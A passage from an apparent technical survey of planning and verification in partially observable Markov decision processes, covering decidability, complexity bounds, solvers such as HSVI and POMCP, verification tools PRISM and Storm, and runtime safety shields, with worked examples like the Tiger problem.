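The algorithm's yes answers are correct for every automaton, but its no answers are reliable only for leaktight automata. This class roughly excludes automata where success depends on two processes running at very different speeds. The game with checks and trials is outside the class when $x = 0.51$, because the number of rounds has to grow exponentially with the number of trials per round. The algorithm fails to detect that this game has value 1, since its graphs are the same as for $x = 0.49$. An algorithm can check whether an automaton is leaktight, and deciding whether a leaktight automaton has value 1 is PSPACE-complete.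 These results don't provide a way to approximate the value when it is below 1.

In ergodic models without observations, any long enough sequence of actions brings all starting beliefs close together, so the distant past hardly affects the present. In Rote's fixed automaton with seven states and six actions, for example, each action gives 99% of its weight to a uniformly random jump, which brings any two beliefs at least 100 times closer together. The last five actions therefore determine the belief to within about $10^{-10}$. An algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward by treating the $6^5 = 7{,}776$ possible sequences of five actions as the states of an ordinary MDP. Longer sequences give any accuracy we like, but the number of states grows exponentially with their length. The exact threshold problem for this automaton is still undecidable.

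A simple way to confirm that a model is ergodic is to find one state that every action has some chance of reaching from every state. But many safety problems can't be ergodic. If a model has both a permanent failure state and a permanent success state, beliefs that start in one never get closer to beliefs that start in the other.

### Observations that always carry some information

The ergodic condition makes the past irrelevant because of how the world moves. Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, get a similar effect from the observations and put no restriction on how the world moves. For a belief $b$, let $Ob$ be the probability distribution of the observation it predicts. They require a number $\gamma > 0$ such that any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

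$$\lVert Ob - Ob' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Two clearly different beliefs must therefore predict clearly different observations. For listening in the Tiger problem, $\gamma$ is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$.

Under this condition, an agent that remembers only a short window of recent actions and observations can still usually estimate its belief well. In the Tiger problem, the most recent hundred growls are nearly always enough to tell which door the tiger is behind. For a fixed $\gamma$, the window length needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, the number of steps and the required accuracy. Planning then takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

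The theorem assumes a fixed finite horizon. Planning over such a horizon is decidable even without the theorem's condition, which only makes it faster. The window grows with the horizon, and the theorem gives no finite window that is enough for an infinite horizon.

We can check in polynomial time that some positive $\gamma$ exists by testing whether the states' observation distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no state's distribution is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. The sensors can be noisy, but there must be at least as many possible observations as states, and no two states can have the same observation distribution. The planning problem for a robot in a building with two identical corridors fails the test, even if the robot could tell the corridors apart by walking to the end.

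## Limits on time and memory

Many realistic models fall outside the decidable classes. A designer can still get an answer for any POMDP by giving the agent a deadline or a fixed amount of memory. The answer holds only up to that deadline or for agents with that much memory, and computing it may take far too long.

### Planning backwards from a deadline

With a deadline, an algorithm can start from the last step and work backwards, a method called backward induction. Let $V_n(b)$ be the best expected total reward with $n$ steps left and belief $b$, and let $V_0(b) = 0$. Then

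$$V_n(b) = \max_{a \in A}\Bigl[\sum_{s \in S} b(s)\,r(s,a) + \sum_{o \in \Omega} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\Bigr]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. For reachability, the reward is 1 on entering the target and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm can't store a separate value for each of the infinitely many beliefs, but it doesn't need to, because the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief. In the Tiger problem, let $p$ be the belief that the tiger is on the left. A plan worth $u$ if the tiger is on the left and $v$ if it is on the right has an expected value of $pu + (1-p)v$, whose graph is a straight line. $V_n$ is the highest of these lines at each $p$, so its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. Smallwood and Sondik based their 1973 algorithm on this property.

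With one step left, there are three lines, one for each action. With two steps left, there are 27 plans, but only five lines are the highest anywhere:

| Plan | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best for $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open the right door whatever happens | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |
| Listen, open the right door after a growl on the left, otherwise listen again | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
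| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Listen, open the left door after a growl on the right, otherwise listen again | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listen, then open the left door whatever happens | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |

An algorithm can discard all but five of the two-step plans before it goes back another step. A three-step plan then consists of one of three first actions and one of those five plans for each of the two observations, which makes $3 \times 5^2 = 75$ candidates instead of 2,187.

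If there are $g$ pieces at one step, there can be up to $|A|\,g^{|\Omega|}$ at the step before. With three actions and five observations, the number of pieces could grow from 3 to 729, then to about $6 \times 10^{14}$, then to about $3 \times 10^{74}$. Discarding pieces often helps a great deal, but not always. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) note in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that exact algorithms take at least exponential time in the worst case.

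### How hard planning with a deadline is

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with hidden states and a deadline is PSPACE-complete. The result assumes that the model lists every state individually and that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of states, for example its square. The theorem doesn't cover horizons written as ordinary binary numbers, because 30 binary digits are enough to specify a billion steps.

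Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time. With three actions, two observations and 50 steps, there are $6^{50}$ histories, or about $8 \times 10^{38}$, so exploring them all takes an enormous amount of time. But the algorithm only has to store the current history and, for each of its 50 levels, the best result so far and a running total.

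A game with a logical formula shows why the problem is hard. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is false, or $x_3$ is true, or $x_4$ is true". The variables are set to true or false in order, alternately by the agent and by a coin flip that the agent sees. Before the game begins, one clause is picked at random and hidden from the agent, and the agent wins if the final settings satisfy it. The model needs few states because it only has to track this one clause. But the agent doesn't know which clause was picked, so to be certain of winning, it must be able to satisfy all of them however the coins land. Deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

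If the agent sets every variable itself and sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here, the proof is the agent's sequence of actions.

Preparing a fast program for the agent in advance probably can't get around these limits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that, even with unlimited time to prepare, there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory during the run.

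### Models described by their features

Engineers usually describe a large system by its features rather than by a list of its states. Liberatore (2004) points out that the list of states is always exponentially longer than the list of features. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states can therefore take exponential time in the length of the feature list. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* calls this exponential increase typical.

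*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classifies many combinations of model description, policy type and observability. The hardest of them require exponential memory. A model with 40 yes/no features has about a trillion states. If it runs for as many steps as it has states, a single history is about a trillion steps long, so the search described above would need an enormous amount of memory as well as time.

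The EXPTIME-complete cases provably can't be solved in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

### What a bounded guarantee says about longer operation

If the task has a deadline, an algorithm can answer both the planner's question and the verifier's question from the section on safety. But a small risk within the deadline doesn't imply a small risk afterwards. A robot that drives away from its charger might be safe for 1,000 steps and run out of battery on the next.

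Suppose instead that we know something about every step. If a run that has been safe so far has a risk of at most $p$ at the next step, the total risk over $N$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

and equals this if the risk is always exactly $p$. A risk of one in a million per step then adds up to about 63% over a million steps. To keep the total to 1%, the risk per step must be about one in a hundred million.

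| Risk per step | Over 1,000 steps | Over 1 million steps | Over 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 1% |

At one step per second, an agent takes a million steps in less than 12 days and 100 million in just over three years.

The total risk can also level off. Suppose 1% of machines have a hidden fault, and a faulty machine causes harm with probability 0.0001 at each step. The risk at the first step is again one in a million. But after a million steps, practically every faulty machine has caused harm and no sound one has, so the total risk is 1% instead of 63%. The longer a machine runs safely, the more likely it is to be sound, so the risk at its next step falls. To calculate the total risk, we therefore need to know how the risk at each step depends on the hidden state, not only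 how large it is at the start.

A designer can extend a bounded guarantee by making it renewable. For example, the designer could require the robot's policy to end every block of 1,000 steps at the charger with a full battery, so that each block starts under the same conditions. If the risk of harm or of missing this end point is at most 0.01% per block, the total risk over 1,000 blocks is at most about 9.5%.

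A guarantee that limits what an adversary can do is harder to extend, because the adversary may gain from waiting, as in the game with checks and trials.

### Controllers with a fixed amount of memory

An agent with limited memory can still run forever. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines a finite-state controller by a finite set of memory values, a starting value and two rules. One rule gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, based on the current memory value and observation. The other gives the next memory value based on the current value, the observation and the action taken.

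We can treat the memory value as a visible part of the state. A controller with $m$ memory values for a model with $d$ states then becomes a memoryless policy for a model with $md$ states, so results about memoryless policies usually carry over to any fixed amount of memory.

A deterministic controller with $m$ memory values specifies an action and a new memory value for each combination of observation and memory value, so there are finitely many such controllers, $(|A|m)^{|\Omega|m}$ in total. With three actions and two observations, there are 1,296 controllers for two memory values and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for ten. An algorithm can evaluate each one in polynomial time, so the threshold problem is in NP. Lusena and colleagues describe a proof that it is also NP-hard.

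In that proof, the agent goes through a logical formula clause by clause, one variable at a time. It sees which variable comes next but not which clause it is in, and its action sets the variable to true or false. It moves to the next clause as soon as it has satisfied the current one, and fails if it reaches the end of a clause without satisfying it. A memoryless agent must give the same answer every time it sees the same variable, so it can succeed only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

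This task is trivial for an agent with enough memory. It could count its steps to work out where it is, then give whatever answer satisfies the current clause, even if that contradicts an earlier answer. A limit on memory can therefore make an easy planning problem hard, even though it makes the general problem decidable.

Restricting the agent to its current observation isn't always a strong limit in compact models. With 40 visible yes/no features, a memoryless policy can specify a different action for each of about a trillion observations. For average reward, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* shows that exponential time is enough to find a policy whose description has polynomial size, even if the policy has memory. For memoryless policies of any size, the upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time, which allows a computer exponential time to check a proof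 of exponential length.

With a deadline, we can also limit the length of the policy's description without limiting what the policy remembers. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this makes the problem complete for the class NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Guessing a short policy is easy, but calculating its expected reward is hard because the policy can react differently to each of exponentially many histories.

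### When the controller can toss coins

Randomness can partly replace memory. Suppose a blind agent must play either $a,b$ or $a,a,b$, and chance has secretly decided which, each with probability 1/2. Any wrong action is fatal. A deterministic agent without memory always plays the same action and never succeeds. If it plays $a$ with probability $x$ at each step, it succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac12 x(1-x) + \tfrac12 x^2(1-x) = \tfrac12(x - x^3)$$

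This reaches a maximum of about 0.19 at $x = 1/\sqrt3$. An agent that remembers how many actions it has taken can play $a,b$ and succeed with probability 0.5.

The best value of $x$ is irrational, so no fraction equals it exactly. An algorithm also cannot try every controller, because there are infinitely many probabilities to choose from. It can instead treat the probabilities as unknowns and check whether, for example, some $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies $\frac12(x-x^3) \ge 0.19$.

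Asadi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the threshold problem for randomised controllers of a fixed size, even those without memory, is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals. This is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and Tarski's method can solve it. Both problems are NP-hard and in PSPACE, but whether they are in NP is a major open question.

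Asadi and colleagues settled the remaining case, the problem of deciding whether controllers with a given amount of memory can get arbitrarily close to certain success. They illustrate it with a blind agent that can wait or commit. Each "wait" has a 1/2 chance of making the world ready, after which it stays ready. "Commit" leads to the target if the world is ready and to a dead end otherwise. An agent without memory can commit with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and wait otherwise. It then succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.98 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But at $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent waits forever and never succeeds, so checking only the limiting policy would give the wrong answer.

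The solution is to give each action a rank $k$ and choose it with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^k$. In the example, "wait" has rank 0 and "commit" has rank 1. If any family of memoryless policies gets arbitrarily close to success, some family of this form does too, and its ranks are short enough to write down. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the process could get stuck anywhere except at the target as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. The problem is therefore in NP, and is also NP-hard. The same holds for parity objectives, and for any amount of memory polynomial in the size of the model.

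| Question about reaching the target | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent succeed with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Can it get arbitrarily close to 1? | undecidable | NP-complete |
| Can it succeed with probability at least $\lambda$? | undecidable | as hard as the existential theory of the reals |

The check with ranks uses only the list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. In the game with checks and trials, this list is the same for $x = 0.49$ and $x = 0.51$. No policy wins with probability above 1/2 at $x = 0.49$, so no fixed amount of memory is enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 at $x = 0.51$. The value at $x = 0.51$ is still 1, but the agent needs more memory to get closer to it, because it has to count more trials in each round.

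### Trying ever larger controllers

A planner could look for the best controller with one memory state, then two, then three. For reachability, the results never get worse and converge to the value. They converge because a controller with enough memory can carry out any plan with a deadline, and such plans come as close to the value as we like.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In the earlier example with six hidden loops, a blind agent must leave its loop from the last state. If each loop is equally likely, the success probabilities of the best deterministic controllers are as follows:

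| Memory values | Best probability of success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/3 |
| 31 | 1/2 |
| 211 | 2/3 |
| 2,311 | 5/6 |
| 30,031 | 1 |

After reaching 5/6, the search would find no improvement for more than 27,000 controller sizes in a row. A planner who stopped there would miss a controller that always succeeds.

No general rule can determine when the planner has searched far enough. If an algorithm could calculate, for every POMDP, how much memory is needed to get within 0.01 of the value, we could approximate the value by finding the best success probability for that amount of memory. But the gap theorem shows that no algorithm can approximate the value this closely for every POMDP.

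### Decidable but intractable

Approximation doesn't generally make these limited problems easy either. Lusena and colleagues show that, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm (P = NP), no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a deterministic memoryless policy worth at least a fixed fraction of the best such policy. This holds for every positive fraction, even 1%.

The proof for 1% uses the task with the logical formula, but with rewards of 200 for success and 1 for failure. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the algorithm must find a policy worth at least 2. Every policy is worth either 1 or 200, so the policy it finds must succeed. The algorithm would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. So would an algorithm that only guarantees a policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy.

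Suppose a blind agent with a deadline must satisfy a clause chosen secretly at random from $m$ clauses. If no assignment satisfies all of them, the agent fails with probability at least $1/m$. Requiring $m^2$ successes in a row lowers its best chance to at most $e^{-m}$, while a satisfying assignment still gives it a chance of 1. With ten clauses, the best chance is either 1 or less than 0.00005. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to compute a blind agent's best probability of success by a deadline to within 0.49. Without a deadline, no algorithm can guarantee this accuracy, however long it runs.

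Lusena and colleagues prove that, for agents that can react to their whole observation history, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best value to within a fixed fraction only if P = PSPACE, which is even less likely. Their proof uses Adi Shamir's theorem that interactive proofs can solve every problem in PSPACE. The agent can convince a randomised verifier almost always if the claim is true and almost never if it is false, as in Condon and Lipton's proof.

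These results describe the worst case, so a fast algorithm may still find nearly optimal policies for many models that engineers use. Some restricted classes also have better guarantees. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, who showed how to approximate the best probability of reaching a goal when at most a fixed number of states can share an observation. For general POMDPs, Lusena and colleagues advise developers not to aim for guarantees of both speed and quality, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to judge a fast method.

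## Approximate solvers and runtime safety filters

No fast method finds near-optimal policies for every POMDP, but some solvers can compute how far from optimal their policy might be. They do this by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. Both bounds are still valid if the solver runs out of time, and the gap between them limits how much better another policy could be.

### Solvers for discounted reward

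Exact backward induction computes the best value for every belief. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, updates the value only at selected beliefs that the agent can reach. Each update adds the straight line for one plan's value, which is also a valid lower bound on the best value at every other belief. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the error depends on how densely the selected beliefs cover the belief space, and that the guarantee on this error relies on discounting.

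PBVI keeps only a lower bound. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI, 2004) adds an upper bound and uses it to decide where to search. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, store the upper bound as a set of points, each a belief with a value, and interpolate between them. The later solver SARSOP also keeps two bounds and concentrates its search on beliefs that near-optimal policies reach. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) traces heuristic search for POMDPs back to a 1973 method by Satia and Lave, which guarantees a near-optimal policy after a finite search if rewards are discounted.

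### One round of HSVI

In the Tiger problem with resets, suppose we accept an error of 3 points and set the discount factor to 0.5 to keep the search short. An agent that listens forever loses 1 point per step, or 2 in total after discounting, so $-2$ is a lower bound on the optimal value at every belief. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 points per step, or 20 in total after discounting, so 20 is an upper bound.

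1. At the starting belief of 0.5, HSVI picks the action with the highest upper bound. This is $-1 + 0.5 \times 20 = 9$ for listening and $-45 + 10 = -35$ for opening either door, so it listens.
2. It then picks the observation that contributes most to the gap, taking into account how likely each observation is. The two growls are equally good here, so suppose it picks the left, which leads to a belief of 0.85. Listening is again the best choice, and a second growl on the left is more likely than one on the right, so the search moves on to 0.97.
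3. At 0.97, opening the right-hand door has an upper bound of 16.7, compared with 9 for listening. HSVI opens the door, which resets the belief to 0.5.
4. The search stops at depth $t$ if the gap there is at most $3/0.5^t$. After three steps this limit is 24, and the gap is only 22. The limit grows with depth because a gap $t$ steps ahead counts for only $0.5^t$ as much at the start.
5. HSVI goes back through the beliefs it visited, starting with the last, and recalculates both bounds from those of their successors.

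| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Bounds before | Bounds after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | −2 to 20 | 5.68 to 16.68 |
| 0.85 | −2 to 20 | 0.86 to 7.54 |
| 0.5 (start) | −2 to 20 | −1.29 to 5.34 |

The second round explores the case where the growls come from the right, because the gap between the bounds is still wide there. This narrows the bounds at the starting belief to $-0.51$ and 1.68, which are less than 3 apart, so HSVI stops and returns the policy that gives the lower bound. The exact best value is about $-0.30$.

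In step 1, HSVI has to pick the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is poor, exploring it lowers its upper bound until another action's is higher. If HSVI picked the action with the highest lower bound, it might keep exploring a mediocre action and never find a better one.

Smith and Simmons prove that HSVI always terminates. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a permitted error of 1, a round in the Tiger problem goes at most 106 steps deep, but the worst-case number of updates is about $4 \times 10^{84}$. They call this limit conservative and found HSVI much faster in practice, but on their larger test problems a gap remained between HSVI's upper and lower bounds on the optimal value when the run ended. An engineer can interrupt HSVI at any time and use its current policy, whose loss compared with the optimal policy is at most the remaining gap.

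### Planning by simulation

POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. Before each action, it repeatedly samples a possible current state and simulates one possible future from it. It keeps an average result for each simulated history and simulates promising actions more often.

If POMCP samples from the correct belief, its estimates converge to the best discounted value as the number of simulations grows. But POMCP gives no bound on the error after a fixed number of simulations. If a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in each simulation, 10,000 simulations will all miss it about 90% of the time, and the estimate then won't reflect it.

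### Why discounted bounds can mislead

We could try using a discounted solver for reachability, with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a discount factor close to 1. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) tested this with SARSOP in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*. In their Refuel6 model, a rover that can't observe its position directly must cross a 6-by-6 grid without running out of energy. In Grid-av 20, a robot must cross a 20-by-20 grid with five obstacles.

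| Discount factor | Bounds for Refuel6 | Bounds for Grid-av 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 0.155 to 0.212 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.39 | 0.332 to 0.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.63 | 0.709 to 0.721 |
| 0.99999 | 0.20 to 0.98 | 0.781 to 0.782 |
| None (actual best probability) | 0.672 | 0.782 to 0.783 |

SARSOP with a discount factor of 0.99 gives an upper bound of 0.39 for Refuel6, although the rover can reach the target with probability 0.672. The bound is correct for the discounted value but not for the probability. If the target were a set of bad states, a verifier who relied on 0.39 would underestimate the risk.

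Moving the discount factor closer to 1 works well for Grid-av 20 but leaves a wide gap in Refuel6 after 15 minutes. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to loops, in which the search keeps returning to the same beliefs.

### Grids and cut-offs

The verification programs PRISM and Storm can bound reachability probabilities without discounting. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid. It replaces a belief between grid points with a random jump to one of the neighbouring points, with probabilities that average out to the original belief. This amounts to giving the agent extra information, which can only help it, so the value of the resulting finite MDP is an upper bound for the POMDP. PRISM then evaluates the policy it found for this MDP on the original POMDP to get a lower bound.

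In the episodic Tiger problem where the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each growl, the best probability of finding the safe door is about 0.977. With a grid of just 0, 0.5 and 1, a belief of 0.85 becomes a 70% chance of knowing where the tiger is and a 30% chance of knowing nothing. Under this approximation, an agent that keeps listening will eventually know where the tiger is, so the upper bound on the probability of finding the safe door is 1.

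A somewhat finer grid doesn't improve the bound. If we divide the beliefs into $n$ equal intervals, the bound stays at 1 for every $n$ up to 43. At $n = 44$, it drops to 43/44, or about 0.9773, close to the true value of 0.9768.

Storm can use a finer grid for some observations than for others, and it creates grid points only as it needs them. For lower bounds, it explores the actual beliefs, starting from the initial belief, and where it stops exploring it uses the value of a simple policy computed in advance. Bork and colleagues report that Storm solves the finite model with a guaranteed relative precision of one in a million, so numerical error has little effect on the bounds.

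These bounds are sound, but they may never meet. Ho and colleagues credit PRISM with convergence guarantees, while Fijalkow and colleagues write that, in general, neither PRISM's nor Storm's bounds are guaranteed to converge. The gap theorem supports Fijalkow and colleagues, because it rules out upper bounds that converge for every POMDP. Convergence is possible in posterior-deterministic models. Bertrand and colleagues showed that it is also possible for the *lowest* probability of reaching a set of states.

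### Heuristic search without discounting

Ho and colleagues adapted HSVI to reachability as HSVI-RP. The main obstacle is that an upper bound can get stuck. In the earlier model where the agent can wait or gamble once, an ordinary update takes the larger of 1 for waiting and 1/2 for gambling, so the bound stays at 1.

HSVI-RP avoids this by periodically recalculating the upper bounds from below. It keeps the upper bounds at the frontier (the beliefs it hasn't explored yet), resets the bounds at all explored beliefs to their lower bounds, and then updates the explored beliefs repeatedly until their values settle. In the example, the value of waiting now starts at 0, gambling raises the bound to 1/2, and it stays there. This works only because waiting leads back to a belief that HSVI-RP has already explored.

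HSVI-RP also merges identical beliefs, gives some preference to rarely tried actions, and searches deeper when progress stalls. Ho and colleagues prove that both bounds are always valid, and that the lower bound converges to the best probability if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. They acknowledge that the upper bound does not converge in some models.

Another approach is to search directly for finite-state controllers. PAYNT searches through controllers with increasing memory and uses Storm to evaluate them. Its successor, SAYNT, alternates between PAYNT and Storm, using the controllers from each to improve the other. Both find only lower bounds, so they can't determine when a controller is good enough. In four of the models that Ho and colleagues tested, SAYNT found a nearly optimal controller within 377 seconds but kept searching until the two-hour limit.

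### How large the gaps are in practice

Ho and colleagues compared these tools on 11 models, using a single processor core with 32 GB of memory and a two-hour limit. They took a few results from earlier papers. The table shows six of the models. "None" means that PRISM ran out of time or memory without producing a bound.

| Model | States | PRISM | SAYNT, lower bound | Storm, upper bound | HSVI-RP |
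|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel6 | 208 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.672 to 0.672 |
| Grid-av 20 | 401 | none | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.782 to 0.783 |
| Refuel8 | 470 | none | 0.445 | 0.509 | 0.445 to 0.446 |
| Drone 4-1 | 1,226 | none | 0.890 | 0.942 | 0.884 to 0.957 |
| Crypt4 | 1,972 | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.33 |
| Refuel20 | 6,834 | none | 0.204 | 0.999 | 0.328 to 0.999 |

HSVI-RP nearly closes the gap in four of these models, usually within seconds. In Refuel20, where the rover has to cross a 20-by-20 grid, the best probability could be anywhere between 0.328 and 0.999. If the target were a set of bad states, the verifier would learn almost nothing from the upper bound.

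The number of states in a model is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. Rocks12, which models a rover that collects rocks, has 6,553 states, nearly as many as Refuel20, but HSVI-RP found the exact value for Rocks12, 0.75, in 2.8 seconds.

All these bounds are valid, so an engineer can combine the best ones. In Drone 4-1, a robot has to avoid a randomly moving obstacle that it sees only at close range. For this problem, the gap between SAYNT's lower bound and Storm's upper bound is 0.052, smaller than HSVI-RP's gap of 0.073. The running-time comparison is less reliable than the bounds, because the tools are written in different programming languages and Ho and colleagues were testing their own algorithm.

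### Shields

A shield is a runtime filter that blocks unsafe actions, whatever policy the agent follows. It tracks the belief support and permits an action only if every support that could result is in a *winning region*. For pure safety, a winning region is a set of supports from which the agent can avoid harm with probability 1.

Suppose a robot's observations show that it is in cell 3 or 4 of a corridor, but not which one, and there is a pit in cell 6. Moving right takes the robot one or two cells, so it might land in the pit, and the shield blocks the move. If the observations showed that the robot was in cell 3, it could only land in cell 4 or 5. The shield would then allow the move, as long as the robot could safely go back or stay put from either cell.

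Often the agent must also finish a task, so Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use a stricter winning region, from which some policy always avoids the bad states and reaches the goal with probability 1. They first tried to compute this region from a compressed representation of the full graph of supports, but the graph's exponential size generally made this impractical. Their faster method uses a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula describes which actions a policy takes after each observation, which states it could reach, and how it gets closer to the goal from each of them.

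1. Ask the solver for a simple policy that succeeds from at least one support not yet in the winning region.
2. Add the supports from which this policy succeeds to the region.
3. Allow later policies to switch to this one as soon as they reach one of these supports.
4. Repeat until the solver finds no new policy.

Junges and colleagues illustrate the third step with a maze. Three identical-looking corridors lead south from a hallway. The middle one ends at the goal and the other two end in traps. An agent that knows it is in one of the outer corridors should go north, along the hallway, then south down the middle. A policy that reacts only to the current observation can't do this, because it would have to go north in the outer corridors and south in the middle one without being able to tell them apart. The solver gets around this by first finding a simple policy that works from the hallway.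 In the next round, it only needs to find a policy that goes north and then switches to the hallway policy.

Junges and colleagues report that the method can handle models with billions of supports. It may miss some winning supports, in which case the shield blocks some safe actions, but it never includes a support that isn't winning.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) adds a shield to the planner POMCP, either by removing unsafe actions before the search or by backtracking when a simulation reaches an unsafe action. The shield must track every possible state to guarantee safety, because a random sample could leave out an unlikely but dangerous state.

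### Shields during learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. Without a shield, the agent may have to cause harm before it learns to avoid doing so. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields on six simulated grid worlds with between 37 and 5,976 states. Each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

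The table shows the average number of safety violations for one learning method over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. In the last two rows, Carr and colleagues began removing the shield after 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
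| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the simulated worlds matched the model used to build the shield. An agent whose shield is gradually removed learns to imitate it quite well, but no longer has any safety guarantee.

Shields often helped the agent earn more reward and learn faster, because the agent spent less time on failed episodes. In a maze full of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps.

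The benefit was small in Evade, where the agent must escape a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Carr and colleagues explain that the shield rarely had to restrict the agent there, and that most of the collisions it prevented were already very unlikely.

A shield can also reduce performance. In a version of the Refuel task with very short episodes, unshielded agents did better because they risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shield made the rover go back to recharge, and the episode ended before it reached the goal. This disadvantage disappeared with longer episodes.

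A shield also can't force the agent to make progress, so the agent might stay safe forever without approaching the goal. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if it keeps trying every permitted action, for example by choosing among them at random. This guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent may take.

### What the designer has to know

As with other almost-sure guarantees, the designer only has to know which transitions and observations are possible. According to Carr and colleagues, if the shield only has to prevent harm, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, since these can only make the shield more cautious. If the shield also has to keep the goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible, because otherwise the only route to the goal in the model might depend on one that doesn't exist.

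In both cases, a missing transition can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the robot in the corridor sometimes slips three cells instead of one or two, but the designer doesn't know this. The shield would let it move right from cell 3, and it could fall into the pit.

### When no action is certainly safe

If the initial support isn't in the largest winning region for safety, every policy has some chance of causing harm, and a strict shield has no safe action to allow. This is true even for the robot with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fall at every step.

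Carr and colleagues warn that a shield designed only to avoid bad states can end up blocking every action. A shield built with the algorithm for almost-sure safety avoids this as long as the model is correct. If the model is wrong, the agent can end up outside the winning region. The designer then needs an emergency action, such as switching the machine off, and has to know that this action is safe.

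Designers can relax the requirement by guaranteeing safety only for a fixed number of steps or by accepting a small risk. In 2020, Jansen and others proposed probabilistic shields, which accept a small risk, for agents that can see the state. Under partial observability, such a shield needs the full belief, not just its support, so it depends on accurate probabilities.

Small risks add up over a long run, so limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. A designer can instead give the agent a risk budget for the entire run. This requires a fallback policy with a known risk, and that risk is easy to compute if the fallback is a finite-state controller.

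Suppose the total budget is 0.01, the fallback has a risk of 0.002 from any belief, and the agent notices harm when it occurs. The agent wants to take a shortcut with an immediate risk of 0.005. Taking the shortcut and then following the fallback has a total risk of

$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.002 \approx 0.007$$

This is within the budget, so the shield allows it. If no harm occurs, the remaining budget is $(0.01 - 0.005)/0.995$, or about 0.005. A second shortcut would again need 0.007, so the shield blocks it. The fallback needs only 0.002 and is always available. The probability that the agent ever causes harm is at most 0.01, however long it runs. But once it has used up its spare budget, it can take no action riskier than the fallback.

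## Verifying a given agent and an agent that learns

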